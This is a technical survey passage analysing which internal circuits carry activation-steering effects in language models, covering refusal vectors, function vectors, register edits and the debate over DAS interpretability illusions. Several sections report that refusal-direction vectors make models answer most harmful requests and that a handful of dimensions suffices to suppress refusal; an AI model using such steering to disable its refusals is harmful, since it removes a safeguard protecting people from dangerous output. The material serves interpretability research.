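Steering should also give different results in the three cases. If either set is enough, a vector that reaches both can still change the behaviour through B while A is frozen. If the model uses different sets for different inputs, freezing A should block steering on type 1 and make little difference on type 2. If the behaviour depends on both sets, freezing A should block most of the effect on both types.

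## Which components carry the effect of a steering vector?

Freezing a circuit during steering shows how much of the effect goes through it, but not which route the rest takes. To find that route, a researcher can search for a circuit in the steered run, as Cheng and colleagues did for refusal. They wanted to explain how refusal vectors work, not to check an existing circuit, which limits what their results can show about ordinary circuits.

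### Searching a steered run

Circuit discovery usually compares a model's runs on two prompts. Cheng and colleagues instead compared the model's states on the same text with and without steering. The two runs are identical up to the steering layer, so the search covers only the edges after it.

Patching every edge separately would take far too long, so they estimated the effects with attribution patching. This method multiplies the change in the signal that an edge carries by the sensitivity of the output to that signal. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

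$$\text{score}(u,v) = (u_{\text{steer}} - u_{\text{base}})^\top \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial\, m\!\left(H_{\text{base}} + \frac{i}{n}\,\alpha S\right)}{\partial v}$$

Here $u_{\text{steer}}$ and $u_{\text{base}}$ are the outputs of $u$ with and without steering, and the derivative is with respect to the input of $v$. $H_{\text{base}}$ is the unsteered residual stream at the steering layer, with one row per token position. Every row of $S$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the coefficient, here 1. The metric $m$ is the logit of the steered model's most likely token minus the logit of the unsteered model's most likely token. The products are summed over token positions.

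The sum over $i$ averages the gradient over $n = 10$ steering strengths, from weak to full, a technique called integrated gradients. The dormant route in the earlier toy model shows why this helps. It adds $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 1.5)$ to the output, so raising $u$ from 0 to 3 adds 6. Multiplying the gradient at the start, which is 0, by the change in $u$ gives an estimate of 0. Using the gradient at the end, which is 4, gives 12. Over ten equal steps, the gradient is 0 for the first five and 4 for the last five, so the average is 2 and the estimate is $2 \times 3 = 6$, which is correct.

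A refusal spans many tokens, so Cheng and colleagues gave the model a complete answer and scored the edges at each position where the steered and unsteered runs preferred different tokens. They did this with both steered and unsteered answers, then averaged the scores over all positions and answers. They kept only the prompts on which steering had worked, which for Gemma 2 2B were 80 of 100 harmful requests and 99 of 100 harmless ones.

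### How localised is refusal steering?

To test a circuit, the researchers steered the model while holding every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the effect on the logit difference:

| Model | Edges after the steering site | Edges in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
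| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

Random circuits with twice as many edges kept less than 10% of the effect, so the search found edges that matter. But a tenth of the edges can involve far more than a tenth of the components. In Gemma, only 99 attention heads and MLP blocks can pass on the effect, so 900 edges could easily involve all of them.

Cheng and colleagues also ran the reverse test, holding the circuit's edges at their unsteered values and letting everything else respond. Almost none of the effect remained, so the vector had no strong route around the circuit. This is partly expected, because the circuits include many of the edges that leave the steering site directly, and freezing those edges stops much of the signal before it reaches any component. Based on the reported percentages, the circuits contain about 38% of these edges in Gemma, 58% in Llama and 62% in Qwen.

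Both tests measure the next token after a fixed text, so they don't show that the circuit alone could produce a whole refusal. They also don't show whether the model uses the same edges when it refuses an ordinary harmful request, because the circuit was chosen for its response to steering.

### Different vectors, similar circuits

The researchers repeated the search in Gemma and Llama with two other refusal vectors. They trained one to make the desired answers more likely, and the other to make the model prefer a desired answer to an undesired one. The three vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

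The circuits found with the different vectors were nevertheless very similar. For any two circuits, about 90% or more of the edges in the smaller one also appeared in the larger one. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of the effect of the others.

One explanation is that most of a vector's dimensions hardly matter. Cheng and colleagues could set 85% to 96% of the dimensions to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the steering effect. The most important dimensions of different vectors overlapped more than expected by chance. Cosine similarity counts all the dimensions, including those that barely affect later components.

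In an extreme version of this test on Llama, 9 of the difference-of-means vector's 3,072 dimensions appeared to be enough to suppress refusal but not to cause it. With only those dimensions left, the vector still made the model comply with 83% of the harmful requests in one test set, compared with 87% for the full vector. But it made the model refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests, down from 97%.

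The three vectors weren't fully independent. The researchers trained the other two on examples of the model complying with harmful requests, which they generated by steering with the difference-of-means vector. They also added all three vectors at the same layer, so the same later components received them. A vector for an unrelated behaviour would have been a useful comparison. If its circuit overlapped with theirs just as much, the shared edges might be the ones that carry almost anything added at that layer.

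### What attention heads copy

An attention head can respond to steering by attending to different tokens or by copying something different from the same tokens. To separate these effects, Cheng and colleagues replaced either the attention patterns or the values that the heads copy in the steered run with those from a run without steering. They did this at every new token of the answer, each time running the model without steering on the text so far.

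They also tested how much of the effect comes directly from the vector. For this, they subtracted the vector from the input to the heads' values, or from the input to the MLP blocks, but left any changes that earlier components had made in response to it. The table gives averages over the three models:

| Intervention during steering | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Average loss, in percentage points |
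|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 83% | |
| Freeze attention patterns | 92% | 71% | 8.8 |
| Freeze values | 32% | 21% | 64.0 |
| Remove the vector from the input to values | 52% | 35% | 47.0 |
| Remove the vector from the input to MLP blocks | 52% | 39% | 45.2 |

Steering changed these rates by about 89 points on average, so the mediated fraction is roughly 0.1 for attention patterns and 0.7 for values. The losses in the table overlap, because the MLP blocks process what the heads have copied. Some of the loss could also come from incoherent text, which would count as a failure to steer on both tests. The test for harmless requests looked for phrases such as "I cannot", and the test for harmful requests asked another model whether the answer was unsafe.

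The small role of attention patterns is partly a consequence of adding the vector at every token position. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention that a head pays from position $i$ to position $j$, $x_j$ the residual stream at position $j$, and $W$ the matrix that converts what the head reads into what it writes. The attention weights from any position add up to 1. Leaving out normalisation, the head's output after steering with a vector $s$ is therefore

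$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(x_j + \alpha s)\,W = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j W + \alpha s W$$

The last term is the same whichever tokens the head attends to, because the vector is present at all of them. Freezing the attention pattern therefore can't remove this term. If the experimenter added the vector at only one position, the head would copy it only to the extent that it attended to that position, so the attention pattern would matter more.

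*Small Vectors, Big Effects* used the same argument to explain how its vector for mathematical reasoning worked in the last block of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Adding the vector only to the values of one head, together with its effect through the MLP, gave the full gain in accuracy. Adding it to the queries or keys, which determine the attention pattern, made little difference.

### When attention patterns matter

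Other kinds of steering work mainly through attention patterns. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studied a method that adds a vector to the queries. An attention head scores every token it could attend to and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Raising all the scores equally leaves the weights unchanged, so this method works only by raising some scores more than others, which shifts attention toward those tokens. Stronger steering more often drew attention away from tokens that the model needed for other tasks.

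Attention patterns can carry nearly all the effect of steering the model's state. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) examined looped transformers, which pass the residual stream through the same layers several times. One of them, Ouro, answered 251 of 256 eight-step requests correctly with steering and none without it. Copying only the attention patterns from the steered run into the unsteered run produced 248 correct answers, while copying only the values had no effect. Putting the unsteered patterns into the steered run reduced the score to zero. In another looped model, the patterns carried less of the effect, and copying the steered patterns raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%.

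The results may differ because the tasks differ. A refusal vector can supply much the same signal whichever tokens the heads attend to, whereas a request with several steps requires the model to find the right information at each step. The indirect-object circuit is closer to the second case, since its S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. Freezing only the attention patterns might therefore block a vector that imitates the repeated-name signal, even though freezing them hardly affects refusal steering.

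### Steering at different layers

Cheng and colleagues steered each model at only one layer, the best one for the difference-of-means vector, and they mention this as a limitation. Their results don't show whether vectors added at different layers would use the same circuit, so a cross-layer check would have to compare the circuits. If a researcher steers at layers 10 and 15, for example, only edges after layer 15 can appear in both circuits. The researcher could measure how much the circuits overlap after that layer, then test whether the edges found with one vector preserve the effect of the other.

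No such comparison of circuits seems to exist yet, but *Small Vectors, Big Effects* compared the directions of the changes that steering causes. The researchers trained a separate vector for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added only one at a time. Many of the vectors improved accuracy by similar amounts. The change that an early vector caused at a later layer was nearly orthogonal to that layer's own vector, which suggests that early vectors don't simply turn into the later ones as they pass through the model.

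The researchers concluded that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. They acknowledge that orthogonal vectors could still produce the same behaviour, so they trained new vectors at two layers and forced them to be orthogonal to the originals. Neither new vector worked as well as the original. This shows that direction matters at those layers, but it doesn't show that vectors at different layers act through different components. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, vectors with a cosine similarity as low as 0.10 had interchangeable circuits.

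The effects of vectors from different layers may converge by the end of the model. The average changes caused by any two vectors from the first 27 layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 at the final layer. The changes still formed two groups, one for layers 0 to 17 and another for layers 18 to 26, which might indicate a difference in mechanism.

The vector for the last layer worked differently. No later blocks processed it, so it acted directly on the logits, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt without steering produced about 75% of the vector's gain in accuracy. Similar gains at two layers therefore don't show that the vectors share a mechanism.

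### Blocking the residual stream

Gautam and colleagues steered a model to ignore misleading suggestions, then blocked the effect at a later layer. They did both only at the final prompt token, so the block closed the only path to the answer. The effect had to disappear, so the result couldn't show which components carried it. Blocking every position in the layer would be just as uninformative for a vector added at every position, because every path to the answer passes through that layer. The test could locate an effect if the experimenter added the vector at many positions and blocked only some of them, or removed only the changes made by particular components.

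Two of their other experiments are more informative. In one, they added vectors to the output of an attention block and measured how much of the effect passed through a later MLP block. That fraction was not fixed in advance, because the residual stream also carries the signal around the MLP. For several pairs of blocks, the fraction had opposite signs for vectors trained on the model's answers and vectors trained on internal activations. The MLP blocks apparently respond differently to the two kinds of vector, even though both travel through the residual stream.

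In the other experiment, they copied a single residual state from a trained model into the original one, using questions that only the trained model had answered correctly. Copying the state at layer 26 corrected 78% of the answers, while copying early states corrected few. Later attention heads in the original model could still read its own states at earlier positions, so the layer-26 copy could have had little effect. Its success suggests that by layer 26, the state at the final token contains most of what the model needs to resist the misleading suggestion.

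### One layer or several

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) steers several layers at once, on the idea that this may be necessary when a behaviour depends on components in many layers. The method uses sparse autoencoders to find features in four or five layers of a model, and connects two features in neighbouring layers of this set if they are active on the same prompts and have similar directions. It keeps the connections that are more common on prompts showing the target behaviour, averages the directions of the connected features in each layer, and adds the resulting vectors at all of those layers.

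The researchers call the connected features a circuit, but the method doesn't measure whether one feature causes another, and they acknowledge that the connections only approximate causal influence. To find out which parts of the method matter, they removed or changed them one at a time. The table shows how much each version reduced the average probability of toxic text and of sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user's stated opinion. A dash marks results they rejected because the text was no longer fluent.

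| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| One middle layer only | – | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| Similar directions not required | – | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Opposed directions only | – | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Random features | – | 0.062 | – | – |

In the results Saadatinia and colleagues report, steering one layer reduced Llama's sycophancy more than their full method did. It also changed the text's perplexity (a measure of how predictable the text is) by only 4%, compared with 49% for the full method. These results contradict their conclusions that steering several layers is necessary and that only the full method meaningfully reduced Llama's sycophancy while keeping the text fluent.

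The toxicity results don't clearly favour several layers either. In Llama, the single-layer and multi-layer versions reduced toxicity equally, and both lowered perplexity to 12% of its normal level, which may mean the text had become repetitive. In Gemma, steering all the layers worked somewhat better than steering one, but so did random features. The single-layer version failed outright only on Gemma's sycophancy, and the experiment tested only one middle layer at one strength.

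Steering more layers also increases the total amount of steering, because the researchers applied the same coefficient at each layer. In another comparison on toxicity in Gemma, they added ordinary difference-of-means vectors at one to four layers. Toxicity fell by 0.101 every time, while perplexity rose from 1.31 times its normal level with one layer to 6.37 times with four. One layer had probably removed nearly all the toxicity that the test could detect, and steering more layers only damaged the text. CircuitSteer's reduction in toxicity grew from 0.040 with one layer to 0.086 with four, and the text stayed fluent. This shows that its vectors combine well, but one layer of ordinary steering still reduced toxicity more, though it made the text somewhat less fluent.

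Successful steering is also weak evidence that the model uses the connections CircuitSteer lists, because very different lists can evidently produce vectors that work. Replacing the non-toxic comparison prompts with unrelated web text produced a new list that had only a 7% overlap with the old one. The new steering vectors were still fairly similar to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, and reduced toxicity by 0.118, compared with 0.167 for the originals.

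## Does successful steering use the model's ordinary mechanism?

Steering can work reliably even if the model reaches the new answer by a mechanism it never uses on ordinary inputs. Comparing answers won't reveal this, because different internal states can lead to the same answer. The model's later steps are more informative. If steering has changed a state that the model computes from, those steps should follow from the new state.

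*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests this on a task with exact rules. It first finds an edit that changes the state, then compares that edit with conventional steering.

### Editing a state

In the task, each move in a series leads to one of eight possible states. Each state has two visible bits and one hidden bit, so "11 1" means that all three are 1. Of the four moves, Q and W always flip the first visible bit, while T and Z always flip the second. The order of the moves therefore doesn't matter for the visible bits, but it does for the hidden bit. Starting from 00 0, T followed by Q leads to 11 1, whereas Q followed by T leads to 11 0. The two versions of the task, $Q_8$ and $D_8$, have different rules for the hidden bit.

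The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the full state, including the hidden bit, after every move. They then gave the model a correct series of written states and edited the residual stream at the token for the current hidden bit, at layer 12 of 28:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the residual stream at that token, $\mu(s)$ is its average when the model is in state $s$, and $\tilde{s}$ is the state with the same visible bits and the opposite hidden bit. $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace, which the researchers call the register. The edit leaves the written text unchanged. It has the form of a small difference-of-means steering vector aimed at one variable at one token.

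Suppose the current state in $Q_8$ is 11 1, and the edit changes the hidden bit internally to 0. The next state should then depend on the move:

| Next move | What it does to the hidden bit here | Next state without the edit | Next state computed from the edited state |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Flips it | 10 0 | 10 1 |
| Q | Keeps it | 01 1 | 01 0 |

An edit to the state should produce a hidden bit of 1 after move T and 0 after move Q, whereas an edit that only pushed the model towards writing 1 would produce a 1 after either move.

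The model's next hidden bit matched the edited state in 80% of $Q_8$ examples and 91% of $D_8$ examples. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or outside the register, produced a match about 2% of the time. This rate is far below 50% because a model that ignores the edit will usually give the right answer for the original state. When the researchers kept the edited state fixed and varied the move, the model was more likely to give the bit for the actual move than for an alternative move, by 57 percentage points in $Q_8$ and 68 in $D_8$.

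The edited activation might also have carried an already computed prediction of the next bit. To check this, the researchers copied an activation from a real sequence that was in the desired state but had continued with a different hidden bit. The model followed the current move in 80% of $Q_8$ cases and 90% of $D_8$ cases, instead of copying the other sequence's continuation. The main results also held in Mistral-7B, where the next bit matched the edited state in 93% and 94% of examples.

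When the model wrote the states itself, its final answer usually followed the edited state. Among runs with no mistakes before the edit, this happened in 84% of $D_8$ runs and 72% of $Q_8$ runs. Runs without earlier mistakes made up 77% of all $D_8$ runs but only 46% of all $Q_8$ runs.

Two comparison models, one without fine-tuning and one trained to write only the final answer, did no better than chance after the same edit. A linear probe could still read the current hidden bit perfectly in both, because that bit was the token in the text. Both models therefore contained information that a probe could read but the edit could not exploit. However, neither model had learned to write the running state, so they may have failed because they couldn't do the task at all.

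### From the edited state to the next one

To find how the edit reaches the next hidden bit, Shih and colleagues ablated 38 later components, mostly attention connections between particular tokens, one at a time. They scored each result by selectivity, the share of examples that follow the edited state minus the share that follow the original one.

In $Q_8$, selectivity depended mostly on one connection at layer 22, which runs from the current hidden bit to the position where the model predicts the next one. Cutting it reduced selectivity by 94%, from 0.595 to 0.035, while no other component accounted for more than 15%. Cutting a similar connection from the visible bits made almost no difference.

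This doesn't make the layer-22 connection the only route. With the connection cut, the model apparently still predicted the next hidden bit correctly in 82% and 79% of unedited examples in two separate samples. After an edit, a selectivity of 0.035 means the model followed the original state only about 48% of the time. The edit could therefore still disrupt the prediction through other paths, even though it no longer reliably redirected it. Ordinary predictions must also have drawn on some other source of information. Information about the written bit may have reached later tokens before layer 12, too early for the edit to change it.

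In $D_8$, the same connection was again the most important, but cutting it reduced selectivity by only 24%. The researchers then chose a set of four connections, three from the current hidden bit and one from the move, and tested it on new samples. Cutting all four reduced selectivity by 68.7% on average, a larger reduction than cutting 99.6% of 1,000 random sets of four attention connections produced.

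One of the four connections, at layer 23, would have looked unimportant if tested by itself. Cutting only that connection lowered selectivity by 0.069, but cutting it after the other three lowered selectivity by a further 0.258. When it alone was cut, the other three had apparently made up for most of the loss.

The register was compact in both tasks, with one dimension enough for the full effect in $Q_8$ and two in $D_8$. A model can therefore store a variable in one or two directions and still use several routes to update it, so finding a single direction that controls a behaviour doesn't imply that the circuit for the behaviour is small.

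### Steering the same task with a function vector

The researchers next steered the $Q_8$ model with a function vector, a steering vector built from the outputs of attention heads that matter for a task. They ranked the heads by how much each one's average output helped produce the desired next bit, then combined the top five. They multiplied the resulting vector by eight and added it at the same layer and token as the register edit.

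The function vector produced the desired next bit in 64.3% of new examples, not far below the 80% for the register edit. But the two methods changed the residual stream differently. The function vector's change was 2.19 times as large, and the cosine similarity between the two changes was only 0.254. Between 5.7% and 13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay in the register, depending on the case. Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vector does not write directly to the register the way their edit does.

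The function vector could still work through the register. A random vector would have only about 0.45% of its energy in a 16-dimensional subspace of a 3,584-dimensional space, so the overlap is at least 12 times what chance would produce. The function vector is also so large that its component along the register edit is about $2.19 \times 0.254 = 0.56$ times as long as the edit. Much of the function vector lies outside that direction, and that remainder may or may not matter.

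A small share of a vector's energy can carry nearly all of its effect. Gao and colleagues tested vectors for multiple-choice questions about social norms and found that the vectors mostly pushed the model towards a particular answer letter. They identified the directions to which the letter scores were most sensitive, then split each vector into a part along those directions and a remainder. The first part had 15.4% of the energy and kept 96.3% of the push towards the letter, while the remainder, with 84.6% of the energy, kept 1.0% of the push. The low energy share in the register is therefore weak evidence about what makes the function vector work.

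The low cosine similarity isn't decisive either, since refusal vectors with even lower similarities acted through nearly the same circuit. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that later layers might convert the function vector into a change in the register, or that the model might use another register or a more distributed representation.

### Natural states and much larger vectors

The researchers also studied function vectors in two word tasks, turning present-tense verbs into the past tense with Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish with Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt had ten worked examples followed by a new word. In a shuffled version, the examples had the wrong answers, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". They tested whether steering a shuffled prompt recreates the state the model reaches on the correct prompt.

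Each intervention's score measures how much it raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a fixed wrong one. A score of 0 means no change from the shuffled prompt, and 1 means the same gain as copying the final token's states from the correct prompt after the chosen block and every later one. This copying serves only to set the scale, because it includes a complete cut and so had to work, at least for the first token of the answer.

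| Intervention at the chosen block | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the state from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural scale | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the same length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference on other prompts, same length | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for the other task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
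| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Copying the natural state at one block had almost no effect, and the function vector at natural scale had almost none either. At full strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. So steering didn't succeed by recreating the final token's natural state at that block.

The vector's direction mattered much more in Llama than in Qwen, where three other vectors of the same length worked about as well as the task's own. The scoring may partly explain the Qwen result. The wrong answer came from the same list as the right one, so for a verb like "walk", the choice would be between "walked" and the past tense of another verb. Even the shuffled examples show that the answer should be in the past tense. A vector could therefore improve the score by making the model rely more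 on the new word, without representing the past tense.

The researchers tested only one task and one layer per model, and chose both because steering worked well there. They warn against treating the results as a general difference between Qwen and Llama. They also copied only the final token's state, leaving earlier tokens as they were in the shuffled prompt. The model may represent the task at other tokens, in several places at once, or only in later layers.

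The last possibility seems particularly likely because of where the researchers extracted and added the vectors. The Qwen vector combines heads from layers 16 to 18, and the Llama vector comes from a head in layer 13, but they added the vectors at blocks 7 and 8. If the model normally gathers information about the task in those later heads, the final token would contain little of it at block 7 or 8. Copying that token's state would then have no effect, since the later heads would still attend to the shuffled examples. The vector could still imitate a signal that the model naturally produces several layers later. Comparing the vector with the natural change at those later layers would be a fairer test.

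Function vectors also don't always need to be so large. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested 12 tasks in six models, with vectors 0.5 to 5 times the size of the average natural difference. Steering reached 83% accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B. But Nadaf measured the natural difference between prompts with and without examples, which is probably a much bigger change than shuffling the answers. How unnatural a vector looks depends partly on which prompts the researcher compares.

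### Adding the vector and then subtracting it

A vector might start a process that soon continues without it. To test this, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual block, then subtracted it from the residual stream at a later block. This left in place everything the blocks in between had written in response. If those blocks had already converted the vector into another representation of the task, the steering effect should have survived.

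The test covered seven vectors each in Qwen and Llama. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector early removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction was delayed until blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. The vector therefore has to remain in the residual stream through much of the model.

These results would also make sense if the vector imitates the output of later heads. In Qwen, the components that normally read the output of heads in layers 16 to 18 must come after those heads. A vector added at block 7 might stay in the residual stream until it reaches those components, and subtracting it earlier would remove the signal before they could read it. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, but the fact that the vector must persist is compatible with ordinary later processing.

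Subtracting the full vector could also leave a push in the opposite direction, if some of the intervening blocks had already erased part of it. Comparison vectors also began to have effects that outlasted their removal, at blocks 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. A lasting effect therefore isn't enough to show that the model has formed a new representation of the task.

### Changing a state or pushing an answer

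The register edit changed the model's answer in whichever direction the next move required. Word tasks have no such moves, so Shih and colleagues used a weaker test. They gave the right answer one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels without changing the task. A vector that helped the model find the right answer should have favoured whichever label the prompt assigned to the right answer.

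Let $g_0$ be the change that steering causes in the score for label 0 minus the score for label 1 when label 0 is right, and let $g_1$ be the same change when label 1 is right. Then

$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

$S$ measures how far steering favours the right answer, and $T$ measures how far it favours label 0 whatever the label means. In Qwen, $S$ was −0.315 and $T$ was −1.094, which gives $g_0 = -1.409$ and $g_1 = -0.779$. Steering pushed the model towards label 1 whether label 1 was right or wrong, and more strongly when it was wrong. In Llama, $S$ was −0.250 and $T$ was 0.225, so steering again did not favour the right answer.

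These vectors evidently don't carry a general signal for "the correct answer". But the researchers built them to produce past-tense verbs or Spanish words, not to select labels. A vector could represent translation well and still interfere with a task that asks for a label.

Vectors made from multiple-choice prompts can encode the answer labels more directly. Gao and colleagues built theirs from activations just before the answer, after the model had processed the options. When they instead used activations from the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the push towards the old letter fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale.

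Nadaf's function vectors behaved differently from vectors that directly raise the answer's score. They worked best in early layers, and when Nadaf converted them into token scores with the model's final matrix, the highest-ranked tokens were mostly nonsense, even for vectors with more than 90% accuracy. Later layers must therefore process the vector to produce the right word, though they may not do so as they would on an ordinary prompt.

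Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, propose a way to compare internal states without knowing a task's rules in advance. They let a state form, choose several later operations, and compare the responses to each. Two states that give the same answer now may respond differently to later operations. In a blind test on 16 artificial models with four kinds of internal design, the method identified the right kind in 14. Comparing a steered state with a natural one in a similar way would be more informative than checking a single answer.

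### Is the register incomplete?

The experiments don't establish whether the register is only part of how the model represents the state. The function vector lies mostly outside the register, which could suggest that the model also represents the state elsewhere. But the vector may act through the part of it that lies inside the register, or later components may convert the rest into the same signal. It is also more than twice as large as the register edit, so it might activate a dormant route.

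The word tasks provide even less evidence on this point. The results show that a particular vector doesn't recreate the natural state of one token at one layer. But the researchers hadn't identified a circuit or a register for either task, so this result couldn't contradict any account of the ordinary mechanism.

$Q_8$ would allow a more direct test, since the researchers know which connection carries most of the register edit's effect. They could add the function vector with that layer-22 connection cut, but they report no such run. They could also remove the part of the vector that lies in the register and steer with the rest. If either change eliminated most of the steering effect, the function vector would probably depend on the same mechanism as the register edit, despite looking so different. If the rest of the vector still worked with the connection cut, it would be acting through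 another route, and the researchers would need to test whether the model uses that route without steering.

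## When does the intervention itself create the bypass?

Steering that still works while a circuit is frozen may be using a dormant route, which carries a signal only because the intervention put it there. In the earlier toy model, activating this route required pushing the state beyond anything real inputs produce, but copying only values from real inputs can also activate a dormant route. The clearest cases come from methods that *learn* which direction in a state to change.

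### Three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input $x$, three hidden neurons and one output, and simply copies its input:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first neuron holds the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is 0 on every input, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

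Instead of patching a whole hidden state, an experimenter can patch only its component along a direction $v$ of length 1. If $h'$ is the state in the other run, the patched state is

$$\tilde h = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\, v$$

Suppose the network runs on $x = 1$ and the patch comes from a run on $x' = 5$. Patching the third neuron gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Now let $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal mix of the first two neurons. The two runs' states differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, so patching along $v$ adds $(2, 2, 0)$. This gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

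The second patch produces the right answer even though the third neuron still has its old value. It takes the difference between the two runs at the first neuron and writes half of it to the second neuron, where it can affect the output. Patching either of these neurons alone would not change the output. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries the input through the network.

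### A learned direction in the indirect-object circuit

Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object circuit, the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers mainly indicates whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening of the sentence. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it did not contribute significantly.

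The researchers searched this MLP's hidden neurons for a direction that carries the position signal. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it gives the desired answer. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names in the opening ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). Swapping the position signal should make the model prefer "John", so they measured how much of the original logit difference each patch removed. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream after layer 8:

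| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect later steps | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, whereas patching one learned direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of this effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected, meaning they can't affect anything later, and a search has many such directions to choose from.

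The residual-stream direction behaved quite differently. Removing the part of it that the name movers can't read changed little, and patching the whole state had a similar effect. The S-inhibition heads also write to this direction in ordinary runs.

Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP direction on new names and sentence templates, so it wasn't just overfit to the training sentences. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. This is perhaps their best evidence, because random weights contain no learned information about names. They expect to find such a direction in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

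The same effect may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing found little. Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in the MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working. Using a dormant route isn't a fault in an editing method, since its aim is to change the model.

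### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a good direction can fail the test of removing the disconnected part, and they show this with the three-neuron network.

The third neuron corresponds to the direction $(0, 0, 1)$. The output depends only on the component along $(0, 2, 1)$, and the projection of $(0, 0, 1)$ onto that direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. If an experimenter patches with this shorter vector, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore removes 80% of the effect of the only neuron responsible for the change in output.

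This figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the subspace that the remaining part spans, which means rescaling the vector to length 1. The patched state is then $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so nothing is lost in this network. Wu and colleagues, however, say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger.

Rescaling doesn't fix the test here, because the misleading direction passes the rescaled version too. The output depends on only one direction, so after rescaling, the relevant parts of both directions are the same vector. With the short vectors, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. The test therefore can't tell the two directions apart in this network, with or without rescaling. It could be more informative in a real MLP with 768 outputs, but it shouldn't be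 the only evidence.

Wu and colleagues also object to the measurement. Patching along the MLP direction made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. They repeated the search and got about the same figure, compared with 70% in the residual stream. They point out that a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also remove about half of the log odds without changing the answer. But the logit difference in this task averages about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it shifts it by roughly 1.6 logits, which is not negligible. Several components usually contribute to a signal like this one, so a single component can matter without reversing the answer.

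Their criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each of those directions on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it might simply force a particular answer. This objection doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, which used new sentences for testing.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements but disagree about how to describe the model. Wu and colleagues think the learned direction shows something real about how the network can respond. The MLP might contain two position signals that normally cancel, and patching one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possibility but find it unlikely that so many MLPs would contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. They also acknowledge that their three-neuron example depends on treating single neurons as the natural units, because after a rotation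 of the hidden layer's coordinates, the misleading direction takes the place of the genuine one.

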